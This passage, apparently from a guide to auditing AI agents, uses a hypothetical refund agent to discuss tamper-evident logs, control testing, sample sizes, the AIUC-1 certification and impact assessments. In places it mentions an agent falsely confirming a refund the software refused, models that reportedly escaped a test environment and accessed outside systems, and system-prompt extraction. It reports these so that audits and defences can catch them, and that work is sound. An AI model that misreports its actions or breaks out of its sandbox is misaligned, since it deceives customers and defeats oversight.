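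The missing entries might also all be second instalments, if the logging software records only one payment when the agent makes two at once. This would be an innocent bug, but it would hide the split refunds that worry the bank. Similar faults do occur. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, as released. When a model requested several actions in one reply, the program refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of tests, the records from 19 of 28 runs lacked actions the model had requested, and nothing in those records revealed a gap.

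If a log entry is missing, someone may still have approved the refund, so the auditor should next check the approval screen's own record. If that record is complete and at least one large refund has no approval in it, Tarnholt's claim that a person approved them all is false. If Tarnholt has lost April's approval record, the auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true. Zhao recommends calling such a claim "undecidable", naming the record that would have settled it, and reporting the loss as a separate finding.

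Tarnholt also runs the payment system, so the bank's list of payments is a better outside record. Neither the payment system's records nor the bank's list would include store credit or vouchers. If the agent can issue those, the auditor needs to match them against another record, such as the vouchers customers have redeemed.

### A hash chain with four entries

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and a change to the data almost certainly changes the code. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, writes this as $h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$, where $H$ is the hash function, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, $r_i$ is the new entry and $\parallel$ joins the two.

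A toy hash chain is simple enough to check by hand. It starts from 1, and each new hash comes from multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the refund in euros, and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Stored hash | Recalculated after somebody changes entry 2 to 190 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1 × 31 + 45 = 76 | 076 | 076 |
| 2 | 340 | 76 × 31 + 340 = 2,696 | 696 | 546 |
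| 3 | 60 | 696 × 31 + 60 = 21,636 | 636 | 986 |
| 4 | 120 | 636 × 31 + 120 = 19,836 | 836 | 686 |

Suppose an engineer changes the 340-euro refund to 190 euros so that it seems to need no approval. When the auditor recalculates the chain, entry 2 gives 546 instead of the stored 696, and verification fails there. Every later hash also fails to match, so the auditor looks for the change at the first mismatch.

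If the engineer also replaces the stored 696 with 546, entry 2 passes and verification fails at entry 3. But if the engineer replaces all three hashes with 546, 986 and 686, the whole chain verifies. The auditor can detect this only by comparing the chain with an earlier copy of a hash, kept where the engineer could not change it. If Tarnholt sent the last hash, 836, to the bank that evening, the auditor can see that it differs from the new last hash, 686. This shows that the log was changed, but not which entry.

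The auditor should therefore get the outside copy directly from the bank and recalculate the chain with software that Tarnholt did not supply. The hash function must also be much stronger than the one in this example, which gives refunds of 1,340 euros and 340 euros the same hash. With SHA-256, which is widely used, finding a replacement entry with the same hash is considered practically impossible.

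### What a valid chain can hide

The engineer could also alter the refund in the afternoon, before Tarnholt sends the evening hash to the bank. The bank would then receive 686, and the false chain would verify from then on. At 400 refunds a day, sending a hash every hour instead of every evening would reduce the number that could be altered this way from 400 to about 17.

No schedule helps detect a refund that never entered the log. If the agent refunded 500 euros between entries 3 and 4 without recording it, all four hashes would still be correct. They would also be correct if the agent's software had originally recorded a 340-euro refund as 190 euros.

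Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to Aider, a coding tool, and made the tool write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs, Aider left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain passed verification every time. They also examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

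Zhao proves that stronger cryptography cannot solve the problem. Suppose a person approved every large refund in one month, and a second month was identical except that the agent issued one extra large refund that nobody approved and did not log it. Tarnholt's entries, signatures and hashes would be the same for both months. An auditor who has only those records must therefore reach the same verdict on both, whatever rule they use to read them. "Approved" would be wrong for the second month and "not approved" would be wrong for the first, so the only safe answer is "undecidable".

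Some proposals for agent logs are clearer about this limit than others. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which stores proof of its logs on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". This covers at most the decisions that reached its recorder, so the auditor still has to check whether the agent could act without going through it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if the operator runs the log, the auditor still has to trust the operator, even when entries can only be added.

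Reading logs carefully doesn't help much either. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 agent records, then showed the originals and the altered copies separately to AI models and people. One model flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered copies, but also 42 per cent of the originals. The human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals. The researchers deliberately made the changes hard to spot, so the models and people might do better with cruder changes. But even a much better reader could not detect the removal of an entry if it left no trace in the rest of the log.

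### Getting a second record

The solution is a second record that the agent's software does not write. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the agent's software and the model, the processes the software started, and the files it changed. They then compared this record with the agent's own in both directions, as the auditor did with payments and log entries. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

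Those results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, in which an honest operator kept the second record. A company under audit may not be honest, so the researchers also compared the second record with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls to the model in that test. Every call matched exactly. Tarnholt's auditor could ask the developer of the rented model for the same kind of evidence, if the contract allows it and the developer still has the data.

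Software can also give the model and the log the same false data. In another experiment, the researchers changed failed test results to passes before either the model or the agent's record received them. The traffic log then contained the false passes too, but the process log showed that the tests had failed. An auditor at Tarnholt should likewise compare the agent's conversations with the money that left the account.

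In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt. The payment processor would sign one for every refund, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The receipts would be strong evidence about refunds, but every receiving service would have to take part, and the receipts would not record why the agent paid. For an ordinary refund audit, a monthly file sent directly from the bank to the auditor would give much of the same protection with much less effort.

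### What the standards and the AI Act require

ISO/IEC 42001 sets few detailed requirements for logs. In Aviso Consultancy's wording, control A.6.2.8 requires an organisation to keep event logs while an AI system is in use and lets it decide whether to keep them in other phases of the system's life. The control does not require a hash chain or reconciliation with an outside record. An auditor can still fault Tarnholt for breaking its own logging rules, so those rules are worth reading first.

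Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the organisations that use the system monitor its operation. The article lists required contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

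Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use high-risk systems. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and would probably not cover Tarnholt's refund agent.

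Two planned standards would add detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging in general, and a European standard, EN 18229-1, will connect logging to the AI Act. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard provides the technical foundation, but only the European one is meant to give a presumption of conformity. Neither appears to have been published by early December 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 reached the final-draft stage in the spring, and DIN, the German standards body, still lists only drafts on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

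CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft, tells organisations to use risk to decide which events to log. A log can therefore follow the standard and still omit many events, so an auditor has to judge completeness against the organisation's own list of events to record. The draft requires organisations to document why they chose those events, how accurate the time stamps are, and what happens if the log runs out of memory. They must also identify their own requirements for protecting the logs, but the draft mentions checks for completeness and tampering only as something that logging "can include".

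CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the European draft of May 2026, is stricter about retention when a system could cause irreversible harm. The provider must then keep logs until people can identify the harm and its cause, which may take far longer than six months. The draft also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. A refund approval that never arrives is therefore an event to consider logging, although most software records only the approvals it receives.

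### Full logging and privacy

The records that best explain a refund are often the most intrusive. For example, a customer may tell Tarnholt's agent that she is returning a dress because she has had a miscarriage. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires companies to keep only the personal data they need and, in many cases, to delete it on request. Article 19 of the AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but data protection law can change it.

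Deleting an entry from an ordinary hash chain breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, avoids this by clearing the encrypted contents of old entries while keeping the entries and their hashes. An auditor can still verify that an entry existed at its position in the chain, but can no longer read what the customer wrote.

*Mandato* stores hashes in place of selected sensitive values, so that the company can later disclose a value and prove that it has not changed. A hash can reveal short or predictable data, because anyone who has the hash of a phone number can hash every possible phone number and see which one matches. Software can prevent this by adding a long, secret random value before hashing, but the company must then store that random value safely for as long as it may need the proof.

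How much Tarnholt needs to keep depends on what it wants to prove. Zhao recommends limiting the second record to the fields needed to decide the claim. For the approval rule, these would be the refund number, order number, amount, time and approver, with no chat. But the auditor has to read conversations, including those in which the agent gave no refund, to find out whether the agent wrongly refuses customers with weak English.

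Suppose Tarnholt deletes chats after 90 days and an auditor arrives on 1 July to examine January to June. The chats from the first three months would be gone. Tarnholt could have the auditor choose a random sample each month and keep only those chats, with names and addresses removed, until the audit is finished. The auditor should choose the sample because Tarnholt would be tempted to keep the chats that went well.

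## Testing whether controls hold

The auditor can see from a complete log which refunds Tarnholt's agent paid, but has to test the company's controls to find out whether they would stop a wrong refund.

### Rules and limits

Tarnholt can put its 200-euro rule in the staff handbook, in the agent's system prompt, or in the payment software. In the handbook or the prompt, the rule works only if the clerk or the model follows it. Clerks forget, and a language model can misread an instruction or give in to a persistent customer. The payment software can enforce the rule regardless of what either does, by holding every larger refund until an approval arrives.

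The auditor should find out early which of these Tarnholt relies on, because they need different tests. Payment software that holds a 201-euro refund on Monday will also hold one on Tuesday, unless somebody changes the code or the settings. One attempt for each type of refund may therefore be enough, along with a record of who changed the software and when. A clerk or a model may follow the rule 99 times and break it the next time, so the auditor needs a much larger sample.

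Companies often describe an instruction to an AI agent as if it were a technical limit. If Tarnholt's policy states that the agent "cannot" refund more than 200 euros without approval, the auditor should ask which piece of software blocks the payment. If the only safeguard is a sentence in the system prompt, the agent has been told not to make the refund but may still be able to.

A limit can also be badly designed. Tarnholt's original approval screen checked each payment separately, so a refund split into two instalments of 170 euros passed even when the screen worked perfectly. Auditors therefore first assess a control's design, meaning whether it would prevent the problem if everything worked as intended. They then test its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it worked that way throughout the period. A sample of 500 correctly approved payments would not reveal the split refunds that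 never reached an approver.

### Five kinds of test

The tests in this table run from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What the auditor does at Tarnholt | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the head of customer service how staff approve large refunds | She may describe the procedure as she believes it works |
| Observation | Watches the approvers for an hour | People take more care when an auditor is in the room |
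| Inspection | Reads the approval records and the settings of the payment software | A record of a click does not show that the approver read the case |
| Repeating the control | Decides the same cases independently and compares the results with the approvers' decisions | Cases that never reached an approver |
| Attempting a forbidden action | Requests a refund that the control should stop, and checks whether any money moves | Other routes around the control, and other days |

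Repeating the control can expose a failure that inspection misses. Suppose the auditor inspects 59 large refunds and finds an approver's name on every one. The auditor then compares the same refunds with the orders and the returned goods, and finds that six customers received more than they had paid. The approvers were probably approving refunds without checking them.

Auditors still need the weaker tests after running a stronger one. Attempting a large refund in June shows whether the payment software holds it at that time. The settings history and February's approval records can show that an engineer switched off the approval screen for nine days that month, which the June test would miss. Inquiry is poor evidence that a control works, but it is often how the auditor learns that staff have a second way to issue refunds.

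### Attempting a forbidden action

*Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission by AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, gives an example similar to Tarnholt's. AIUC sent it to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In the example, the risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The company being audited shows the auditor which tools the agent may use, the limits on its transactions and the records of its tool calls. An independent tester then attempts actions outside the agent's authority. The report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, the fixes and the results of the retest.

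The tester has to check the payment system, because the agent's account of what happened is unreliable. The agent might produce a confirmation of a 500-euro refund that the payment software has refused. That message would mislead a customer, which is a fault, but the control has held.

If the agent refuses the request, the payment software never receives it, so the limit remains untested. The auditor should also have Tarnholt's engineers send an over-limit refund straight to a test copy of the payment software. Otherwise the auditor may report that Tarnholt has two safeguards when only one has been tested.

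The auditor should also check that legitimate refunds still go through. Software that blocked every refund would pass every test of forbidden actions, and staff would soon find a way around it.

These tests need the company's written permission and an environment cut off from real customers and outside systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after getting out of a testing environment, according to CFO Dive.

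### How many items to test

In a typical month, Tarnholt pays about 2,400 refunds above 200 euros. If a fraction $p$ of them lack approval, one randomly chosen refund has an approval with probability $1-p$, and $n$ randomly chosen refunds all have one with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent, the auditor needs a sample large enough that a clean result would be unlikely at that rate:

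$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(0.95)} \approx 58.4$$

The auditor therefore needs a sample of 59 refunds. If all of them have an approval, the auditor can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. This means that if the true failure rate were 5 per cent or more, a sample of 59 would contain at least one failure at least 95 times in 100. The confidence level is not the probability that Tarnholt's own rate is below 5 per cent, which also depends on what else the auditor knows about Tarnholt.

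An auditor who wants to allow for one failure needs 93 refunds, because the probability of finding either none or one must now be at most 5 per cent:

$$0.95^{93} + 93 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{92} \approx 0.05$$

The auditor has to choose between the two plans before looking at any refunds. If the auditor starts with 59, finds one failure, and then extends the sample to 93 in the hope of finding no more, the company gets two chances to pass. At a true failure rate of 5 per cent, it would pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5.

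| Failure rate to rule out | Sample size if no failures are allowed | Sample size if one failure is allowed | Unapproved large refunds a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 240 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 120 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 2 or 3 |

Even if a sample of 59 refunds contains no failures, there could therefore be nearly 120 unapproved refunds a month. If an accountant finds an approver's name on 58 of 60 refunds, the failure rate in the sample is 3.3 per cent, but the rate across all refunds could be as high as about 10 per cent.

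The sample in the bottom row is larger than the number of large refunds Tarnholt pays in a month. At that point it is easier to have a computer match every refund with its approval. Sampling is more useful for work that a computer can't do reliably, such as judging whether an approver should have refused a refund.

How the auditor draws the sample matters as much as its size. If the auditor picks 59 refunds from all 12,000 in a month, only about 12 will be large enough to need approval, and a clean result then rules out only failure rates above roughly 22 per cent. The sample also has to cover the whole period. With 59 large refunds drawn at random from January to June, the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the nine days when the approval screen was off, but no chance if all 59 come from June.

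The same arithmetic applies to test conversations with the agent. If $n$ random trials produce no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence, because $\ln(0.05)$ is close to −3. If the agent handles 2,000 random refund requests without a mistake, its failure rate is probably below 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent. At 12,000 refunds a month, that could still mean up to 18 failures.

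The trials must resemble the requests that customers make. If the tester writes 20 scripts and runs each one 100 times, the results show how consistently the agent handles those 20 situations, but they are much weaker evidence of how it handles the thousands of others.

### When the calculation fails

The sampling formulas assume that chance decides which requests the agent receives, which isn't true when a thief chooses them. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains an unusual combination of requests that makes the agent pay a refund it shouldn't. A test of 2,000 random conversations has a 98 per cent chance of missing it. If Tarnholt's customers have 12,000 refund conversations a month, they will trigger it by accident about once every eight months. A thief who discovers the combination can use it every day and tell others, so the number of wrong refunds depends on how hard thieves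 look for such combinations.

For attacks, a failure percentage is therefore less informative than a description of the testers' skill, the time and access they had, and what they achieved. If they got nothing through in two days, Tarnholt has some evidence about how the controls would hold against similarly skilled attackers who spend two days trying.

KPMG (2026) announced that one of its agents had undergone more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to manipulate its instructions. It told CFO Dive that the tests revealed no "critical or major" vulnerabilities, which leaves room for minor ones. These results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the tests included attacks designed to cause trouble. The rule of three would put the rate below a third of a per cent only if the tests had been random trials without a failure.

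Software limits help here because they do not depend on predicting the attack. If Tarnholt's payment software requires approval to pay any customer account more than 1,000 euros a month, a thief who fully controls the agent still needs another account for each additional 1,000 euros that month.

The calculation also fails when the system changes after the test. The 2,000 trials covered the model, prompt, tools and settings that the agent had that day. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, different permissions or approval thresholds, new customer groups and changed threats. Tarnholt controls only some of these. Its agent could stay the same while an expansion into Poland brought in thousands of customers whose language the testers never tried.

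AIUC recommends retesting only the parts affected by a change if the company can show which parts are unaffected. This works well for payment software, where engineers can trace what a setting affects. It is harder to justify for a new model, which may respond differently to any request, so Tarnholt should repeat all its tests of the agent after a change of model.

### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC-1 combines a review of documents and settings with tests of the agent itself. AIUC began as an insurance start-up and launched publicly in July 2025 with 15 million dollars from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*).

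The version of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Prevent the agent from acting beyond its authority |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for harmful output at least every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict the tools the agent can use and cap its transactions |
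| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each type of change to the system |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks |

Each requirement has controls that a company should have and, in many cases, optional ones. For a refund agent, the most relevant requirement is D003, on unsafe tool calls. Under D003, a company should check each tool call before it runs, enforce rate limits and transaction caps, and log what the agent does. Tamper-evident logs and human approval for sensitive actions are optional. Tarnholt could therefore hold an AIUC-1 certificate without any human approvers, so a bank that cares about human approval should ask whether the audit covered it.

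Under requirement D004, outside experts must test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. Similar requirements cover invented answers, harmful output, answers outside the agent's purpose and risks that the company defines itself. The two requirements about society are weaker because a company can meet them by documenting its safeguards, with test results from the underlying model's developer as the main evidence.

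Sensiba, one of the audit firms, writes that AIUC updates the standard every quarter to keep up with new research and incidents. By comparison, the text of ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023. Frequent updates make sense when attack methods change within months, but two companies certified in the same year may have met different requirements, so a buyer should check the version.

According to Schellman, AIUC begins certification by helping the company close any gaps in its policies and technical safeguards, and then tests the agent. An outside auditor reviews the evidence for the controls, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the results. Sensiba says the auditor must examine production code, configuration and logs. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not have to examine the running system nearly as closely.

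Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor in February. Coalfire (2026) received provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. Sensiba also lists BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the audit of operational controls. "Accredited" can mislead here, because the accreditation comes from AIUC itself, not from an outside body such as ANAB.

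KPMG's certified agent, aIQ Capture, interviews the firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise. KPMG names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other certified companies. The audit-software company Fieldguide announced certification for its agents in May 2026 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). The finance-software company BlackLine followed in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

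Schellman and Sensiba both describe thousands of adversarial scenarios or prompts, while KPMG counted just over 900 tests. The counts may differ because one test can include several prompts, or because the number depends on the agent. The count is not much use to a buyer who doesn't know the pass mark. According to a description of the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, an interview with Schellman's Danny Manimbo and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, a company either passes the adversarial tests or doesn't, but someone still has to decide which failures, and how many, an agent can have and still pass.

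On 19 October 2026, the AICPA announced its joint certification with AIUC, which adds AIUC-1 to SOC 2. Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. "First" and "comprehensive" are sales language, but the combination makes sense because a SOC 2 Type II examination could show whether Tarnholt's approval screen worked from January to June, and an AIUC-1 test could show whether the agent can get a forbidden refund through today.

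The partnership could also make the auditors more accountable, since SOC 2 work is subject to peer review. Peer review would improve the AIUC-1 half only if the reviewers also examined the firms' work on the agent.

### Why documents and tests belong together

Singh (2026), in *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, describes a hypothetical AI assistant that passes a company's security review. The vendor has the right certificates, and the security team's test questions find no problems. Weeks later, an employee gets the assistant to reveal its entire system prompt in a casual conversation. The example is plausible, since a few friendly test questions were unlikely to expose the weakness.

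According to AIUC, certificates held by a model's developer and tests of the model itself do not establish that a company renting the model has configured its agent properly. The developer can't know, for example, that Tarnholt let its agent issue vouchers without a limit.

Tests alone also leave gaps. If a tester gets a 500-euro refund through, the result shows that the control failed once. The auditor needs change records to find out when the fault appeared, and repair records to find out whether anyone fixed the cause. Documents cover the months between tests and identify who can switch off the refund limit. A company might tune its agent to pass a familiar set of tests, and an auditor who reads the configuration might notice.

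Both kinds of work cost money, and an agent that suggests titles for product photos needs little of either. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that the amount of testing should depend on an agent's purpose, authority, access and potential impact. She cautioned that KPMG's new certificate does not remove the risk.

### When the owner of the standard sells insurance

The main objection to AIUC-1 is that AIUC has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict at every step. He compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC earns more if more companies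 pass, and each certificate may also bring in an insurance customer.

AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. This is a better incentive than the rating agencies had, but its strength depends on who bears the losses. The podcast's description mentions insurance through Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks. If those insurers paid most of the claims and AIUC mainly earned a commission, a lenient certificate would cost AIUC little. Insurance also gives AIUC no direct reason to be strict about certified companies that buy no policy or harm that the policy excludes.

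AIUC's help before the test is arguably a more serious problem than the insurance. AIUC helps a company fix its safeguards, tests the result and decides whether to issue the certificate. Certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 are not allowed to combine these roles. The outside auditor reduces this conflict of interest, but the company chooses that auditor from firms that AIUC has approved.

AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. It also warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning also applies to AIUC-1, because if AIUC tests every certified agent, a weakness its tests miss could be present in all of them.

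Tarnholt's bank could still accept the test results as evidence if it asked for more than the certificate. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because the company chooses which agent to certify. He also recommends asking for the latest quarterly test, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The bank should also ask what AIUC changed in the agent's safeguards before testing them, and how much of any insured loss AIUC would pay itself. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the bank could hire a tester with no stake in the certificate to attempt forbidden refunds on a test copy of the system.

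## Comparing written procedures with what people do

Tests of logs and controls show what Tarnholt's agent and payment software do. Customers also depend on staff following written procedures, such as assessing the likely effects on people before each change to the agent. BSI advises auditors to ask three questions about everything they examine: whether the company has written down what it does, whether it does what it wrote, and whether it does it well. Auditors can answer only the first question from documents alone.

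### Following a real event

The auditor first reads the procedure and marks every statement that could turn out to be false. Suppose Tarnholt's policy states that before any change to the agent goes live, the product manager writes an impact assessment and the legal manager approves it. For each change, the auditor can check who wrote the assessment, who approved it, and whether the approval came before the release.

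Next, the auditor picks some real changes. They should come from the release history of the agent's software, because the folder of assessments would not include a change that nobody assessed.

For each change, the auditor asks for the records people made at the time, including drafts, comments, the approval and the messages in which engineers agreed to release it. A summary that Tarnholt writes for the audit is weaker evidence, because its author knows what the auditor hopes to read.

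The auditor then interviews the engineer, the product manager and the legal manager separately, and asks each about the same change. The auditor asks "What happened on the day you released the voucher feature?" rather than "Do you assess every change?", because someone who knows only the policy could easily say yes to the second question. ISO & IAF (2020) also mention comparing different sources, which matters here because people misremember dates. The auditor checks an engineer's account against a record or a second person before relying on it.

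The 2026 edition of ISO's auditing guidelines expands the advice on remote audits. Video interviews save travel, but the auditor can't see whether a manager is sitting beside the camera. If Tarnholt refuses to let an engineer speak alone, the auditor should put that in the report, because ISO expects auditors to disclose significant obstacles.

When practice differs from the written procedure, sometimes the procedure is at fault. For example, Tarnholt's approvers may phone customers before refusing a large refund, although no document tells them to. Tarnholt should then add this step to the written procedure.

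### What each document can show

| Document | What it can show | What it cannot show | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | Which AI systems the company knows it has | That the list is complete | Software invoices and staff accounts with AI services |
| Risk and impact assessments | Which harms somebody considered, and when | That the assessment affected a decision | Release dates, and changes made because of the assessment |
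| Model documentation | Intended use, test results and known limits | That the live system uses the model in that way | Settings of the running system |
| Change approvals | Who approved a change, and when | That the approver understood it | An interview with the approver |
| Incident records | What staff reported and how the company responded | Incidents that nobody reported | Customer complaints and refunds that staff corrected by hand |
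| Training records | Who attended | What they learned | Their decisions on real cases |
| Minutes | What a meeting decided, according to the person who wrote them | That anyone carried it out | The work that should have followed |

Gaps in these documents are common. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often see documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that requirements for keeping it up to date are less clear than in fields such as healthcare. *ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors*, a software vendor's guide, recommends asking when each entry in the inventory was last updated, because companies add and replace AI systems quickly.

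An empty incident record also needs an explanation. Tarnholt's own sample suggested about 180 wrong refunds a month, so a month with no entries would mean staff weren't using the record.

For impact assessments, the auditor can use as a checklist the guidance standard ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), which has headings for the places and languages in which people use the system, the people it directly affects, its possible failures, foreseeable misuse, and measures against harm. If Tarnholt's assessment for its expansion into Poland never mentions Polish, somebody probably copied it from an earlier one. The law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* adds that a company should specify who signs off an assessment and what triggers one.

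### Five late assessments

Tarnholt changed its agent 24 times last year. To confirm that number, the auditor takes the release history directly from the system that installs the software, then compares it with the history of the system prompt, the agent's permissions and the model developer's notices of new versions. The auditor finds no other changes, and the folder contains 24 assessments.

The auditor now compares the date of each release with the date its assessment was approved. The auditor takes the approval times from the document system, which neither the product manager nor the legal manager can edit, because anybody can type a date on a cover page. In five cases, the approval came after the release.

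| Change | Released | Assessment approved | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the greeting | 6 February | 9 February | 3 |
| Wording of the returns advice | 20 March | 24 March | 4 |
| New model version | 8 May | 21 May | 13 |
| Permission to issue vouchers | 11 September | 1 October | 20 |
| Wording about late parcels | 27 November | 30 November | 3 |

The legal manager says she approved the voucher change by phone the day before its release. In a separate interview, the engineer remembers the call but says she asked him to wait for the assessment. Neither has a note of the call. The auditor can therefore report that Tarnholt has no evidence of approval before the release, and should record the disagreement instead of deciding whose memory is better.

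Five of the 24 changes (21 per cent) broke Tarnholt's own rule, but the changes were not equally important. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a new impact assessment when a company proposes a significant change. If six of the 24 changes were significant, then a third of those six had late assessments, namely the new model and the vouchers. The three wording changes broke only Tarnholt's stricter rule, although an auditor can fault the company for that as well.

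When the product manager finally assessed the voucher change, she found that the agent was giving vouchers to customers who were entitled to refunds. By then, 300 customers had accepted one. A minor nonconformity would be enough if all five changes had concerned wording, but the voucher change seems to justify a major one, because the assessment was supposed to find this problem before it affected any customers. Tarnholt could reply that its own process found the problem and that staff stopped it the same day, and some auditors would accept that as a reason for a minor grade.

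**Finding the cause.** "The engineers forgot" would only restate the failure. In a certification audit Tarnholt has to find the cause, and the auditor checks whether the records support it. Tarnholt notices that all five late assessments belong to releases made on a Friday, when the legal manager doesn't work. It released seven of the year's 24 changes on Fridays, and for the other two she had approved the assessment earlier in the week. If lateness had nothing to do with the day, the chance that all five late cases would fall among those seven releases is

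$$\binom{7}{5} \Big/ \binom{24}{5} = \frac{21}{42{,}504} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

This somewhat overstates the case, because Tarnholt looked for a pattern after seeing the dates and could have found a different one. But two engineers independently say they released on Fridays because nobody was there to approve the releases and the software let them go ahead. The releases therefore went out without approval because the legal manager has no deputy and the release software never checks for an approval.

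**Checking the remedy.** Tarnholt offers the 300 customers their money to correct the consequences. To prevent a recurrence, it appoints a deputy and changes the software to block any release without an approved assessment. Over the next four months it makes eight more changes, all with assessments on time. This is limited evidence that the remedy worked, because if each assessment still had a 5 in 24 chance of being late, the probability of all eight being on time would be $(19/24)^8$, or about 15 per cent. The auditor would need to see 13 changes in a row with on-time assessments to bring that probability below 5 per cent.

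Friday releases are more informative, since five of last year's seven were late. If that rate had continued, the chance of three on-time releases in a row would be $(2/7)^3$, or about 2 per cent. A direct test is even quicker. On a test copy of the system, the auditor asks an engineer to try to release a change without an approved assessment, and checks who can override the block.

The auditor should also check whether engineers have found a way around the new rule. They might now label changes as "settings", which need no assessment, or bundle several changes into one release. The assessments may also have become shorter and more alike now that every release requires one.

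### Certified on paper

A company can have every document a standard requires and still work much as it did before. Researchers call this decoupling. They have studied it mostly with ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO 14001 (environmental management), which share their structure with ISO/IEC 42001. Companies often seek these certificates because customers demand them, so they have a reason to satisfy the auditor but no particular reason to change daily work.

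Olivier Boiral, a Canadian management researcher, published case studies in 2007 of organisations certified to ISO 14001. He found that much of what staff did under the standard was ceremonial, meant to show conformity and only loosely connected to their daily work. Case studies can show how this decoupling happens, but not how common it is.

Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared the environmental performance of facilities with and without an ISO 14001 certificate, and divided the certified ones by how well they had implemented the standard. Certified facilities as a whole did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones. Only those with high-quality implementation did. Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that the weak implementers were firms that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems.

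The comparison shows that the certificate alone was a poor guide to which facilities performed better. It doesn't prove that careful implementation improves performance, because well-run facilities may both follow standards carefully and pollute less for other reasons. The comparison also suggests that auditors could check when staff edit their documents. If Tarnholt's staff edited its risk assessments only in the three weeks before each yearly audit, they are probably maintaining them for the auditor.

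### What AI companies promise and what they do

Large AI developers publish commitments, and outsiders can try to check whether the companies keep them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each.

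The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure what companies disclose, and a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with a low score may have kept its promises, because most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private.

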